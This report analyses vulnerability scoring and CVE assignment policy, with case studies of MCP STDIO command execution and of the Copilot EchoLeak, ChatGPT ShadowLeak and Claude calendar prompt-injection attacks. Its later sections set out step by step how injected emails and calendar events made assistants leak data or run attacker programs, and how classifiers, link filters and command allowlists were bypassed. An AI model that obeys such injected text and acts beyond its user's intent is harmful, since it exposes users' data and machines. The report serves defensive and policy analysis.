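FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) keeps the instruction to assume the vulnerable configuration. It adds a metric called Attack Requirements, which CERT/CC's *Attack Requirements* defines as the "prerequisite deployment and execution conditions" that enable an attack. The analyst sets the metric to None or Present. FIRST's examples of Present include attacks that depend on winning a race between two operations and attacks in which the intruder must get between two communicating computers.

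Careful analysts could reasonably disagree about whether a non-default setting counts as a requirement. The security company Assured thinks it does, and quotes a worked example about a flaw in the web server NGINX. The flaw existed only if someone had built the server with a certain module and configured it, and neither was the default. But if the analyst first assumes that the module is present, as the specification instructs, there seems to be no requirement left to record.

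Changing Attack Requirements from None to Present often has little effect on the score. For example, it lowers a 9.3 only to 9.2. The metric is mainly useful because a customer can see in the vector that the attack depends on some condition and look up what it is.

### Scores for one customer's own systems

The CVSS base score describes a reasonable worst case across all installations. A separate set of environmental metrics adjusts that score for one organisation, taking into account its own protections, such as firewall rules and access lists.

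A company that runs Ray on a secure network that can't be reached from the internet could change the attack vector to Adjacent, which lowers its score from 9.8 to 8.8. If the company also put its own login in front of the cluster, so that an attacker needed an ordinary account, the score would fall to 8.0. Both lower scores are in the High band. The company could also lower the impact ratings by running the software with reduced privileges.

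A customer can also raise a score. If a product normally requires an administrator's password but a company has removed that requirement, the company should record that an attacker needs no privileges on its system.

This arrangement is a sensible answer to the supplier's complaint that not every customer is exposed, because each customer can correct the score for its own network. It works only if customers do so, which FIRST recommends but does not require. NVD does not provide environmental assessments, and could hardly know how each customer's network is set up. Many people will therefore see only the base score. FIRST asks publishers of version 4.0 scores to label a score that uses only base metrics "CVSS-B", so readers can at least see that nobody has adjusted it.

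### Who can publish a score and how to contest it

FIRST lets anyone use CVSS if they follow its guidelines and publish the vector with the score. One flaw can therefore have several scores that look valid, and how to challenge each one depends on who published it.

| Publisher | When it gives a score | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|
| The CNA, often the supplier | If it chooses to | Ask the CNA, then use the CVE Program's dispute process |
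| CISA | For some flaws that the CNA did not score | Raise an issue or propose a correction on CISA's GitHub page |
| National Vulnerability Database | For prioritised flaws, usually only if the CNA gave no score | Email NIST to request a score or a new analysis |
| Private databases, such as Snyk's | Under their own policies | Contact the company |

CISA never overwrites a CNA's part of the record. If the CNA later adds its own score, CISA removes the one it supplied, and if both remain by mistake, the CNA's takes precedence. Meta could have replaced CISA's 6.3 at any time by publishing a score, but had not done so by the end of October 2026. The NVD marks the flaw as "Deferred" and has not scored it either, so its users see only CISA's score.

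### The database's cut in its own analysis

Until April 2026, NIST in principle gave every flaw in the National Vulnerability Database its own severity score, even when the CNA had already supplied one. On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely do this. CVE submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST analysed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still could not keep up.

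NIST also stopped reanalysing every record that changes after NIST has added its own details. It now reanalyses a record only when it knows of a change that materially affects those details. NIST moved unanalysed records that entered the database before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category and will consider them as resources allow.

As a result, the supplier's score now matters more. A supplier that is a CNA and considers an attack to be the customer's fault can publish a low score, and neither NIST nor CISA will routinely publish a second one beside it. Customers can email NIST for a separate score, but they first have to suspect that the supplier's is wrong. The vector helps because customers can check its details, such as whether an attack requires privileges, against the advisory.

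Suppliers often know their products best, and FIRST gives this as a reason for them to provide base scores. The Llama Stack case also shows that a government score can be less accurate than a private one. CISA's score was probably too low, and Meta had not argued for a lower score. The main loss is the second opinion, which sometimes revealed a scorer's mistake.

### Disagreements between trained analysts

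Professional analysts often disagreed when NIST still checked other organisations' work. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023) compared NVD's and CERT/CC's answers for the same flaws, metric by metric. For one flaw, one organisation answered that an attacker needed no privileges, while the other answered that an attacker needed administrator access. They also disagreed on whether the attack affected availability.

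As with Llama Stack, the disagreement over CVE-2019-9509 was whether an attacker needed no privileges or low privileges. According to the comparison, somebody had described the attacker as a "user" without mentioning high privileges. One word in a description can change a score, so CNAs have good reason to state plainly whether an attacker has to log in.

Such differences can be large. A flaw that scores 9.8 when an attacker needs no privileges scores 8.8 when the attacker needs low privileges and 7.2 when the attacker needs high ones. These cases show how disagreements arise but don't measure how often trained people disagree.

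Even a single organisation's scores can be inconsistent. CISA scored Ray's missing login 9.8 and Llama Stack's socket flaw 6.3, although both let someone on the network run code without logging in. Differences in network access do not explain the gap, because CISA gave both flaws the same attack vector, though the Llama Stack socket may have been harder to reach in practice.

### SSVC: a decision instead of a number

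FIRST warns against using CVSS alone to judge risk, because CVSS measures severity. A severe flaw that no attacker is using may be less urgent than a moderate one under attack. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) addresses this with a decision tree, a series of questions whose answers lead to a recommended action.

CISA publishes its answers to three of these questions for each CVE record it analyses. As CISA's *Unlocking Vulnrichment* explains, they concern:

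- **Exploitation:** whether attackers are using the flaw. The possible answers are none, a public demonstration, or active use.
- **Automatability:** whether attackers can exploit the flaw at will or need to do some preparation each time.
- **Technical impact:** whether the flaw is likely to give an attacker full control or something less.

According to Security Boulevard's *CISA's Vulnrichment Aims to Fix the NVD* (2024), the tree has four outcomes. "Track" means the flaw poses no immediate threat, and "Track*" means it may need closer monitoring. "Attend" calls for a step such as alerting people inside the organisation, and "Act" calls for reducing the danger as soon as possible.

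SSVC has no formula for turning several debatable answers into a precise-looking decimal. If two people reach different decisions, they can find the question they answered differently. None of the three questions covers whether a customer's settings expose the product, so each customer has to check that separately.

For Llama Stack, CISA recorded no exploitation, no automation and total technical impact. Under CISA's procedure, the total impact rating alone qualified the flaw for further analysis, which can include a CVSS score. CISA therefore probably calculated the CVSS score of 6.3, which rates three impacts as Low, because it had first judged the technical impact to be total.

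CISA's answer on exploitation is now out of date. CISA recorded "none" on 24 October 2024, but Oligo later published demonstration code, so the answer should change to a public demonstration. According to a CVE Program notice, CISA will update its SSVC answers when a CNA adds relevant information to a record, but Meta has not changed its part of this record since publication.

Attackers still seem to have little interest in the flaw. GCVE lists a 31 October 2026 estimate of a 0.9% chance of exploitation activity in the next 30 days. A company with many urgent repairs could reasonably fix a less severe flaw that attackers are using before this one, even if it accepts Snyk's score of 9.8.

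## The Model Context Protocol: a flaw in a specification or in the products that use it

The pyzmq maintainer's argument that Meta was responsible for the Llama Stack flaw concerned one library and one product. In 2026 Anthropic made a similar argument about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools, databases and services. Anthropic created MCP in late 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. Anthropic still maintains the main software kits for it, and OpenAI, Google and most makers of AI coding tools have adopted it.

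OX Security, which sells software security tools, argued that MCP itself has a flaw that lets attackers run commands. Anthropic replied that MCP works as intended and that developers who build on it have to check what input strangers can send to it. The CVE Program might need only one ID for the protocol if OX is right, whereas each vulnerable product needs its own if Anthropic is right.

### How the STDIO transport starts a program

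An MCP server is a program that offers a tool, such as a database search. An MCP client is the part of an assistant's application that uses the tool. The two can communicate over a network or locally through STDIO (standard input and output). With STDIO, the client starts the server on the same machine and exchanges text with it. Local servers can work with a user's files and programs, as Anthropic's Claude Desktop Extensions do.

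To use STDIO, the client needs a configuration entry that contains a command and its arguments, such as an instruction to start Python and run a certain file. Most developers leave the rest to a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made library for their programming language. The SDK starts whatever program is in the entry. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that if the program is not an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the program has run.

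This is harmless when a developer wrote the entry, or when people set up tools on their own laptops, because they could run the same command anyway. It becomes dangerous when somebody else can write or change the entry.

### How outsiders could change the entry

OX Security came across the problem in GPT Researcher, a research assistant that lets users add custom STDIO servers, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. OX published its findings in April 2026. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* covers Anthropic's official kits in every supported language and lists Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that is highly critical of Anthropic and promotes its author's own security tool, adds Kotlin, C#, Go, Ruby, Swift and PHP.

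In several products, an attacker could add an STDIO server through an ordinary settings page. Agent Zero and Fay allowed this for anyone who could open their web pages, while Bisheng required an account, which anyone could register for. The settings pages of Letta AI and DocsGPT offered only network connections, but the software behind them accepted an STDIO entry if someone altered the request. In Windsurf, an AI code editor, prompt injection could lead the assistant to write the entry itself.

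Flowise and Upsonic already accepted only certain commands as a precaution. OX bypassed both restrictions because some of the permitted programs could start other commands.

OX also submitted a test version of a malicious server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it. This is a different problem, because a user who installs a malicious server has already chosen to run the attacker's program, so starting it more safely would not help much.

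### What the figures measure

OX's headline figures were more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 public servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

The first figure appears to be a sum of download counts. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic's Python kit had 73 million downloads, LiteLLM 57 million and FastMCP 22 million, which makes 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the kit, so one installation can count twice, and automated build systems often download the same package repeatedly. The total also includes installations where no outsider can change an STDIO entry.

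OX got the second figure, 7,374 servers, from Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. OX reports running commands on only six live services, though Flyingpenguin describes all 7,374 servers as confirmed vulnerable. A Shodan search can show that strangers can reach a server, but not that they can add an entry to it.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 MCP services online on 28 April, so thousands of exposed machines are plausible. However, Censys counted servers that accept network connections, while OX's finding mainly concerns clients that start local servers. Smimite, whose team checked its own MCP server after reading the advisory, similarly argued that the headline suggested a broader problem than the technical finding, which was about untrusted launch settings in clients.

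OX does not explain in its summary how it arrived at 200,000. Flyingpenguin treats the number as an estimate of exposed servers, while *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* also applies it to developers who would each have to check their input correctly. None of the three figures is a count of victims.

### Anthropic's position and the wording of its policy

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. In its reply, quoted by Flyingpenguin, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and added, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." Anthropic considered the developer responsible for checking the input. It declined to change the protocol and did not object when OX said it would publish.

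OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 13 products and libraries whose developers also rejected OX's reports, including ones from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. Some answered that their product exists to let users run code, others that they only supply the connection, and others that a sandbox contains the damage. OX accepted that a sandbox protects other users' data but pointed out that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

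According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic updated its documentation after OX's first report to advise that MCP adapters, especially STDIO ones, "should be used with caution". But in April the Python kit's security policy still explained only how to report a flaw and gave no warning about STDIO.

According to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) security page from July 2026, a client and a local server may run with the same privileges, and the software development kit (SDK) does not protect either from the other. The page states that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges has to enforce that separation. The project does not accept vulnerability reports that show only that one side can crash or overload the other, unless an attacker can reach the affected SDK code through one of MCP's network connections.

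This wording deals with malicious clients and malicious servers, but the attackers OX described were often outsiders who got a non-malicious client to start a program of their choice. Many of them would have attacked over a network, but through a product's own web page rather than an MCP connection, so the exception for network connections probably would not bring reports of these attacks back into scope.

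### Would one change have protected everyone?

According to flyingpenguin, OX proposed that the kits start only programs listed in advance in a manifest file, block high-risk commands, and refuse commands that vary while the product is running unless the developer has turned on a "dangerous mode". OX also proposed that marketplaces require signed manifests from developers whose identity they have checked. OX claims that one change to the kits would "instantly propagate protection to every downstream library and project".

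"Instantly" is too strong, because a new kit protects customers only after the product's developers adopt it and the customers update. The proposals also differ a lot in how much they would achieve.

OX got around the lists of permitted commands in Flowise and Upsonic, which is evidence against relying on a simple list. Flyingpenguin concludes from the Flowise case that developers cannot solve the problem by filtering input. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's advice, but a similar filter inside the kit could fail in the same way. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic's strongest technical answer is that filtering would either break the connection or move the malicious code one layer down. A software developer commenting on the Tom's Hardware article argued that an attacker who controls both the launch command and the server can put the malicious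 code in the server.

A manifest would be stronger. If a product needs five known servers, its developer could list them, and an outsider could start only those servers. However, many products let users add any server, so their developers would have to let users edit the manifest, and an outsider who gained access to the settings page could edit it too.

The dangerous mode would alert developers to the risk, but it would not block an attack on a product that had turned it on. PyTorch's weights-only default likewise does not protect a product that turns it off, as the flair case showed. The kit receives a command as plain text, with no record of who wrote it. Unless developers could register fixed commands in advance, even those whose commands were safe would need to turn on the dangerous mode, and developers would soon take the warning less seriously.

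Anthropic could therefore have made this mistake less common, and the lack of any warning in the Python kit's policy is hard to defend. But OX has not shown that one change would have protected every product.

### The CVE records for individual products

An August 2026 copy of OX's advisory lists 12 CVE IDs from OX's research. The last column gives each ID's status in that advisory, except where an entry mentions OX's April summary.

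| Product | CVE ID | Who could set the command | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Users with a key | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | An attacker using prompt injection | All versions affected |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Someone who altered a request | Hosted service fixed; 0.15.0 affected |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Anyone who registered | All versions affected, but "patched" in April |
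| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Someone who got past its list | Versions above 3.1.0 affected |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Someone who got past its list | Warning added in 0.72.0 |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Logged-in users | Versions up to 4.10.0 affected |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Anyone who could reach it, or a malicious web page | 3.3.7 to 3.4.4 affected |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Anyone who could reach it | All versions affected |
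| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Anyone who could reach it | 4.3.1 affected |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Anyone who could reach it | All versions affected |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Anyone who could reach it | 0.3.1 affected |

LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, had no ID in this list, although OX found 915 copies of it on the public internet and reported the flaw on 11 January. Its maintainers did not acknowledge the report directly until 18 March. GCVE (2026) records an MCP configuration flaw in LangFlow, CVE-2026-6599, but it concerns a different file from the one OX described. Letta AI also had no ID, though it had fixed its hosted service.

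**LiteLLM** passes an organisation's requests on to different language models. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, emphasised that an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key. They described a fix with two main parts. LiteLLM now accepts only seven programs for launching a server unless a customer adds more, and only administrators can add or test a server. The restriction to administrators probably gives more protection, because the seven programs include Python and others that can run almost any code they are given. OX used one of them to get past Flowise's list.

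The official record leaves out much of this. MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) appeared on 15 July, three months after the fix was public. It gives the vulnerable version as 1.18.10, far below 1.83.7, and lists the supplier, product and version as "n/a", so a scanner that relies on those fields cannot match it. CISA scored the flaw 9.8, assuming that an attacker needs no privileges. Counting the key as low privileges would have lowered the score to 8.8.

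A second LiteLLM record, CVE-2026-42271, covers two functions for testing an MCP server before saving it. According to The Hacker News (2026), any logged-in user could run commands through these functions from version 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog in June because attackers were using it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reported that US civilian agencies had until 22 June to deal with it, and that no details of the attacks were available. GCVE (2026) shows that in November, decoy servers run by the Shadowserver Foundation were still detecting activity aimed at the flaw.

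Dholakia and Jaffer had listed the same test functions under CVE-2026-30623, but MITRE's description of that ID mentions only creating servers. In July, CISA recorded no exploitation for it. A customer who looked up only the ID in OX's report could therefore miss that attackers were already exploiting a closely related flaw, although the same update fixes both.

**Windsurf**'s CVE record appeared on 15 April, and NVD's *CVE-2026-30615 Detail* (2026) had no score for it in May. By late August, Enginsight's *CVE-2026-30615* showed a score of 8.0, or High, although OX calls the flaw Critical. The score assumes that the victim does nothing, as in OX's description of a "zero-click" attack. But OX also says that the victim first visits a malicious website and copies a prompt from it. If the analyst had counted that as user interaction, the CVSS 3.1 formula would have given 7.3.

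OX found similar weaknesses in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. These tools ask the user for approval before changing the configuration, and their makers did not accept the reported weaknesses as vulnerabilities.

### One ID or many

Rule 4.2.14 of the CVE Program covers a product that is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality or specification. What a CNA does depends on a factual question:

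| Is there a secure way to use the specification? | What the CNA does |
|---|---|
| Yes | Must assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation |
| No | Must assign a single ID |
| The CNA is uncertain | Should assign different IDs |

OX offers good evidence that the answer is yes. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, it labels a fixed command written by the developer "intended behavior" and a command taken from user input "bad practice". A developer who follows the first example uses STDIO without giving outsiders control of it. OX also advises developers to block outside input or let users choose only from trusted, preconfigured commands. Both are possible with the existing kits. DocsGPT and Letta AI could simply refuse STDIO entries, since their settings pages never offered them.

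The best argument for no is that some products let users add any server. A fixed list would remove that feature, and the filters in Flowise and Upsonic failed. But such a product can still restrict who adds servers, as LiteLLM now does, or run each server in a sandbox. If it lets strangers add any server and gives that server full access to the machine, it is dangerous because its developers chose to combine the two. The rule also requires only that a secure way exists, not that it suits every product.

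OX could instead rely on 4.2.13, which requires one ID when several products are vulnerable because they share the vulnerable code. Many of the affected products pass the command to the same function in Anthropic's kit. But products that pass that function a fixed command are not vulnerable. The difference is that the vulnerable products accept a command from an outsider, in code that each product's developers wrote. LiteLLM's developers could also fix their product without a change to the kit, which suggests that the flaws are independent.

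The better reading is therefore that the flaws should get separate IDs, and a CNA that is still uncertain should also assign them separately. Other researchers' findings had already been given separate IDs. OX lists five earlier CVE IDs for flaws with the same cause, including flaws in LibreChat and Cursor.

Anthropic could still have good reason to change the kits, even if the CVE Program has no reason to assign an ID to the protocol. Rule 4.2.14 does not depend on how easily a developer can make the mistake, and OX made more than 30 disclosures about that mistake.

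Separate records also help customers more than a single MCP record would. If CNAs merged the existing IDs into one, they would have to reject the redundant ones, and LiteLLM's customers would have to find their fixed version in a record covering a dozen or more products. CISA left Ray's missing login out of the KEV catalog while no patch existed, so it might also have been slower to add a general MCP flaw. It could set a deadline for updating LiteLLM because a fixed version was available.

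### Changes to the protocol since the report

The changes the MCP project has described on its security pages concern its procedures and documentation. A Model Context Protocol page from June 2026 describes a Security Interest Group that reviews threats and passes work to the teams responsible. The page lists isolating STDIO processes as work for the team that handles connections. On the July page, the project asks maintainers who receive a report about one kit to check whether the others have the same flaw, so that it can release fixes together. Neither page announces a limit on the commands a kit will start.

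Forkast reported that the US National Security Agency identified STDIO and optional authentication as structural risks in guidance in May and again in a joint advisory with CISA in June.

The July wording will make it harder for suppliers to pass responsibility back to Anthropic. A developer who built an STDIO settings page in 2025 could say that the Python kit's policy contained no warning against it. Developers can now read in the policy that the kit provides no sandbox, so a CNA has a stronger reason to assign the next such flaw to the product.

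## Copilot and Claude Desktop Extensions: two prompt injections, one CVE

In most of the MCP flaws, an outsider could change which program a client started. An attacker can also use prompt injection to misuse the access and tools an assistant already has, without changing any settings. Of two reports of such attacks, only one led to a CVE.

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and files. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published a CVE record, although customers had nothing to install. In February 2026, LayerX, a browser security company, reported that a calendar event could lead Claude Desktop Extensions to run an attacker's code. Anthropic declined to act, and the flaw has no CVE ID, according to BeyondMachines'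 *Claude Desktop Extensions vulnerability exposes users to zero-click RCE*.

| | EchoLeak | LayerX's report |
|---|---|---|
| Where the flaw could be fixed | Microsoft's servers | Software on the user's computer |
| What the attacker sends | An email | A calendar event |
| What the user asks for | An answer to a question about work | Help with recent calendar events |
| Possible harm | Theft of emails and files | Control of the computer |
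| Supplier's response | Fixed by May 2025 | Declined to fix |
| CVE ID | CVE-2025-32711 | None |
| Severity score | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD | 10 from LayerX |

### How an email could make Copilot leak data

When someone asks Copilot a question, it searches for relevant emails and documents and adds their text to the language model's input. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how an attacker could exploit this:

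1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, and Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's app tries to load the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker.

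Microsoft had three protections against this. A classifier looked for prompt injection in incoming text, a filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, and the app could load images only from approved sites. Aim bypassed all three. The filter missed one standard way of writing a link, and one of the approved sites was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from anywhere.

EchoLeak probably would not have qualified for a CVE ID if it had only fooled the classifier. Under the CVE Program's rule 4.1.6, a CNA should not treat evading an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. But EchoLeak also relied on specific mistakes in the link filter and the list of approved sites, and it let a stranger get an organisation's data.

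Microsoft would have had a weak case for blaming its customers' configuration, even though each organisation had chosen to give Copilot access to its mail. Reading mail is an ordinary use of Copilot, and Microsoft had built protections specifically to stop outside messages from controlling it. Those protections were evidence of a security policy, much as Keras's safe mode was.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May. Both companies published their accounts on 11 June. Microsoft had found no sign that attackers had used the flaw. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) quoted Tim Erlin of the security company Wallarm, who said both sides appeared to have "handled this one well".

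### CVE records for services that customers cannot update

Flaws like this in hosted services did not always get CVE records. Cloud suppliers used to say little about flaws they had fixed unless customers had to act. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that the CVE Program changed its rules in 2019 to allow an ID for a cloud flaw that "requires customer or peer action to resolve". Microsoft then assigned IDs when it had a specific message for customers.

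The CVE Program's 2024 rules went further and recommended an ID if either a flaw could do significant harm or other people had to act or assess the risk. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) emphasised that either condition was enough. The company announced that it would issue CVE IDs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act.

Microsoft decides for itself which flaws to label Critical and does not follow the CVSS bands. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (Microsoft, 2026) describes another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, that let an attacker obtain information. Microsoft scored it 6.5, which is Medium under CVSS, but labeled it Critical. According to the notice, Microsoft has already fixed the flaw and published the CVE ID only for transparency.

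EchoLeak's record is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service" so that customers don't waste time looking for an update. The CVE Program forbids the tag if the flaw also affects software that customers run themselves. Microsoft's list of security updates has a column showing whether customers need to act, which they can use to filter out these records.

Tools that ignore the tag can give odd results. GCVE (2025) shows an estimate from November 2026 that gives EchoLeak a 7.2% chance of exploitation activity in the next 30 days, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier. That is about eight times the estimate for the Llama Stack flaw, which customers may still need to fix. A security team that sorted its work by this number alone would start with EchoLeak, which requires no action from them.

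The blog avleonov asked what purpose a CVE ID serves when the supplier has already fixed a cloud service for everyone. One answer is that an attacker may have taken data before the fix. EchoLeak's victims would have struggled to detect this, because they would have seen only a broken image, and the request for it could have come from Microsoft's own servers. A public record at least gives an organisation a reason to ask Microsoft questions.

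EchoLeak's record contains little else of use. It describes the flaw in one sentence, has a dash where the version number would normally go, and does not indicate how long customers were exposed or what traces to look for. Customers had to rely on Microsoft's statements and Aim's research for those details.

Outsiders can also obtain CVE records for hosted services. In the short post *Re*, Mark0 summarised a mailing-list discussion of two CVE IDs for Convercent, a hosted whistleblowing platform. The supplier had not responded publicly, but participants argued that the records should stay published with the hosted-service tag.

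### ShadowLeak: a similar flaw in ChatGPT

ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers information from many sources, when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an email with instructions, hidden from view, that told the assistant to find sensitive information in the inbox and send it to an attacker's website. OpenAI's servers sent the data, so the victim's browser and the employer's security software might have recorded nothing.

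OpenAI received the report in June 2025, fixed the flaw in early August and acknowledged in September that it was resolved. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives a CVE ID for EchoLeak but none for ShadowLeak. OpenAI's CNA policy, which dates from November 2025, would have allowed it to omit a server-side flaw like this from the catalogue.

With either flaw, an email from a stranger could make a hosted assistant send out private data, and only the supplier could fix it. The harm therefore does not explain why the two flaws would be treated differently. Microsoft's policy favours a CVE record in this situation, but OpenAI's does not. The CVE rules recommend, but do not require, an ID for a flaw that could do significant harm.

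### What the calendar attack required

Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that a user can install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. They connect the Claude app to other software and to the user's files. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a demonstration that depended on several conditions:

- **Installed tools.** The user had connected Claude to Google Calendar and installed an extension that can run commands, such as Desktop Commander.
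- **Permission.** According to Anthropic, the user must also have allowed these tools to run without asking each time.
- **A request.** The user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it".
- **A malicious event.** An event on the calendar contained plain instructions to download a program and run it.

Claude read the event, treated its instructions as part of the task and used the other extension to carry them out. The attacker's program then ran with the user's full privileges. LayerX did not have to hide or disguise the instructions.

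LayerX's headline figure of more than 10,000 users is the number of people it believes actively use the extensions. The figure does not show how many of them had connected a calendar, installed a tool that runs commands, and allowed both to work without prompts. Probably fewer people were open to this attack.

LayerX emphasises that no confirmation prompt appeared, but does not say whether its researchers had turned prompts off beforehand. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes Anthropic's response that the attack requires a user to have "granted permission to run them without prompts". Both accounts could be true if the researchers had given that permission earlier, but the missing prompt would be much more serious if prompts were off by default.

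### "Zero-click" and the score of 10

Aim and LayerX both called their attacks "zero-click". The term is accurate in that the victim doesn't have to open an attachment or click a link, but it is misleading if it suggests that the victim does nothing. Copilot leaked data only when it answered a question, and Claude ran the program only after the user asked for help with the calendar.

EchoLeak needed only an ordinary question that led Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email. The user in LayerX's example gave the assistant more discretion, directing Claude to the attacker's text with a vague instruction to act. LayerX argues that a human assistant would have understood this as a request to sort out scheduling conflicts. That is a fair criticism of Claude's judgement, but a user who asked only for a list of events would have been at less risk.

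Microsoft and NVD both set the CVSS User Interaction metric for EchoLeak to "None", meaning that nobody besides the attacker had to take part. A score of 10 in version 3 requires the same value, so LayerX must have chosen it too. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that he had based the 10 on versions 3.0 and 4.0, but LayerX's report does not include the vector others would need to check his reasoning.

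The next table shows how the scores would change under CVSS 3.1 if the user's request counted as user interaction. The LayerX row assumes the worst possible impact.

| Score | Nobody else takes part | The user takes part |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| EchoLeak, NVD | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Calendar attack, LayerX | 10 | 9.6 |

Microsoft has answered this question both ways. It rated the June 2026 Copilot flaw as needing a user's participation. The rest of that flaw's vector matches NVD's for EchoLeak, so Microsoft's score for it was also the 6.5 in the table.

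A score of 10 also requires the harm to cross into a separately protected system. Microsoft assumed that it did for EchoLeak and NVD did not, which explains part of the gap between their scores. The assumption is doubtful for the calendar attack, because the extension already had full access to the user's computer. If the harm does not cross into another system and the attack requires the user to take part, it would score 8.8. LayerX's 10 was therefore too high, although 8.8 is still rated High.

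The OECD's incident monitor published an AI-generated entry, *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users*, which classed LayerX's report as an incident that had "directly led to harm". LayerX had described a demonstration and named no victims. Because the flaw has no CVE record, there was no official entry to correct that impression.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". It described the connection between Claude Desktop and MCP servers as "a local development tool" that runs in the user's own environment. Users choose which servers to run and what to permit, and the servers can reach whatever those permissions allow.

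Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez gave a fuller explanation in CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026). Because users control the servers and their permissions, she argued, "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and by the security controls already on their system. She recommended the same caution with MCP servers as with other third-party software. She acknowledged that prompt injection affects all language models and said Anthropic was working on it.

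Whether this is convincing depends on which parts of the attack the user actually chose.

| Part of the attack | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Connecting Google Calendar | The user |
| Installing an extension that runs commands | The user |
| Letting the tools run without prompts | The user, according to Anthropic |
| Running extensions without a sandbox | Anthropic, according to LayerX |
| Letting text from one tool trigger another | Anthropic, according to LayerX |

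Anthropic's statement covers the first three rows well, since someone who installs a program that runs commands should expect it to do so. But the user did not decide to let a stranger choose the command through a calendar entry, and Claude did not ask the user whether to allow it.

Martinez's comparison with third-party software also misses this. Caution when installing software helps people avoid malicious programs, but neither extension in LayerX's demonstration had to be malicious. A careful user could have checked that both extensions did what their developers promised and still been attacked through an invitation.

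Specialists know well that harmless parts can be risky in combination. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads text an attacker can influence and can send data out. Ordinary users may find such risks much harder to see. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* gives an example involving an MCP server for Slack. Slack automatically visits links in messages to create previews, and an attacker could use those visits to carry data out of the organisation. A user unaware of this might think it safe to let an assistant post unsupervised to one private channel.

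In its published statements about LayerX's report, Anthropic does not point to a warning about this kind of combination. Its documentation for a different product, the coding assistant Claude Code, comes closer. It recommends using MCP servers from trusted providers and running tools in a virtual machine, especially when they interact with outside web services. Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, a summary of reporting by The Register, notes that the desktop extensions were marketed as sandboxed and as having permission controls. Paz disputed that their container should be called a sandbox. If customers read that the extensions were sandboxed, they had less reason to expect that a calendar entry could take over the whole computer.

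### Could Anthropic have prevented it?

Roy Ben Alta, chief executive of the AI company Oakie.ai, told CSO Online that nobody can "fix" an agent's ability to chain actions, because that is what agents are for. He thought companies should control which extensions their staff install, but also wanted Anthropic to improve its permission boundaries. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, blamed the lack of a common standard defining what agents may do.

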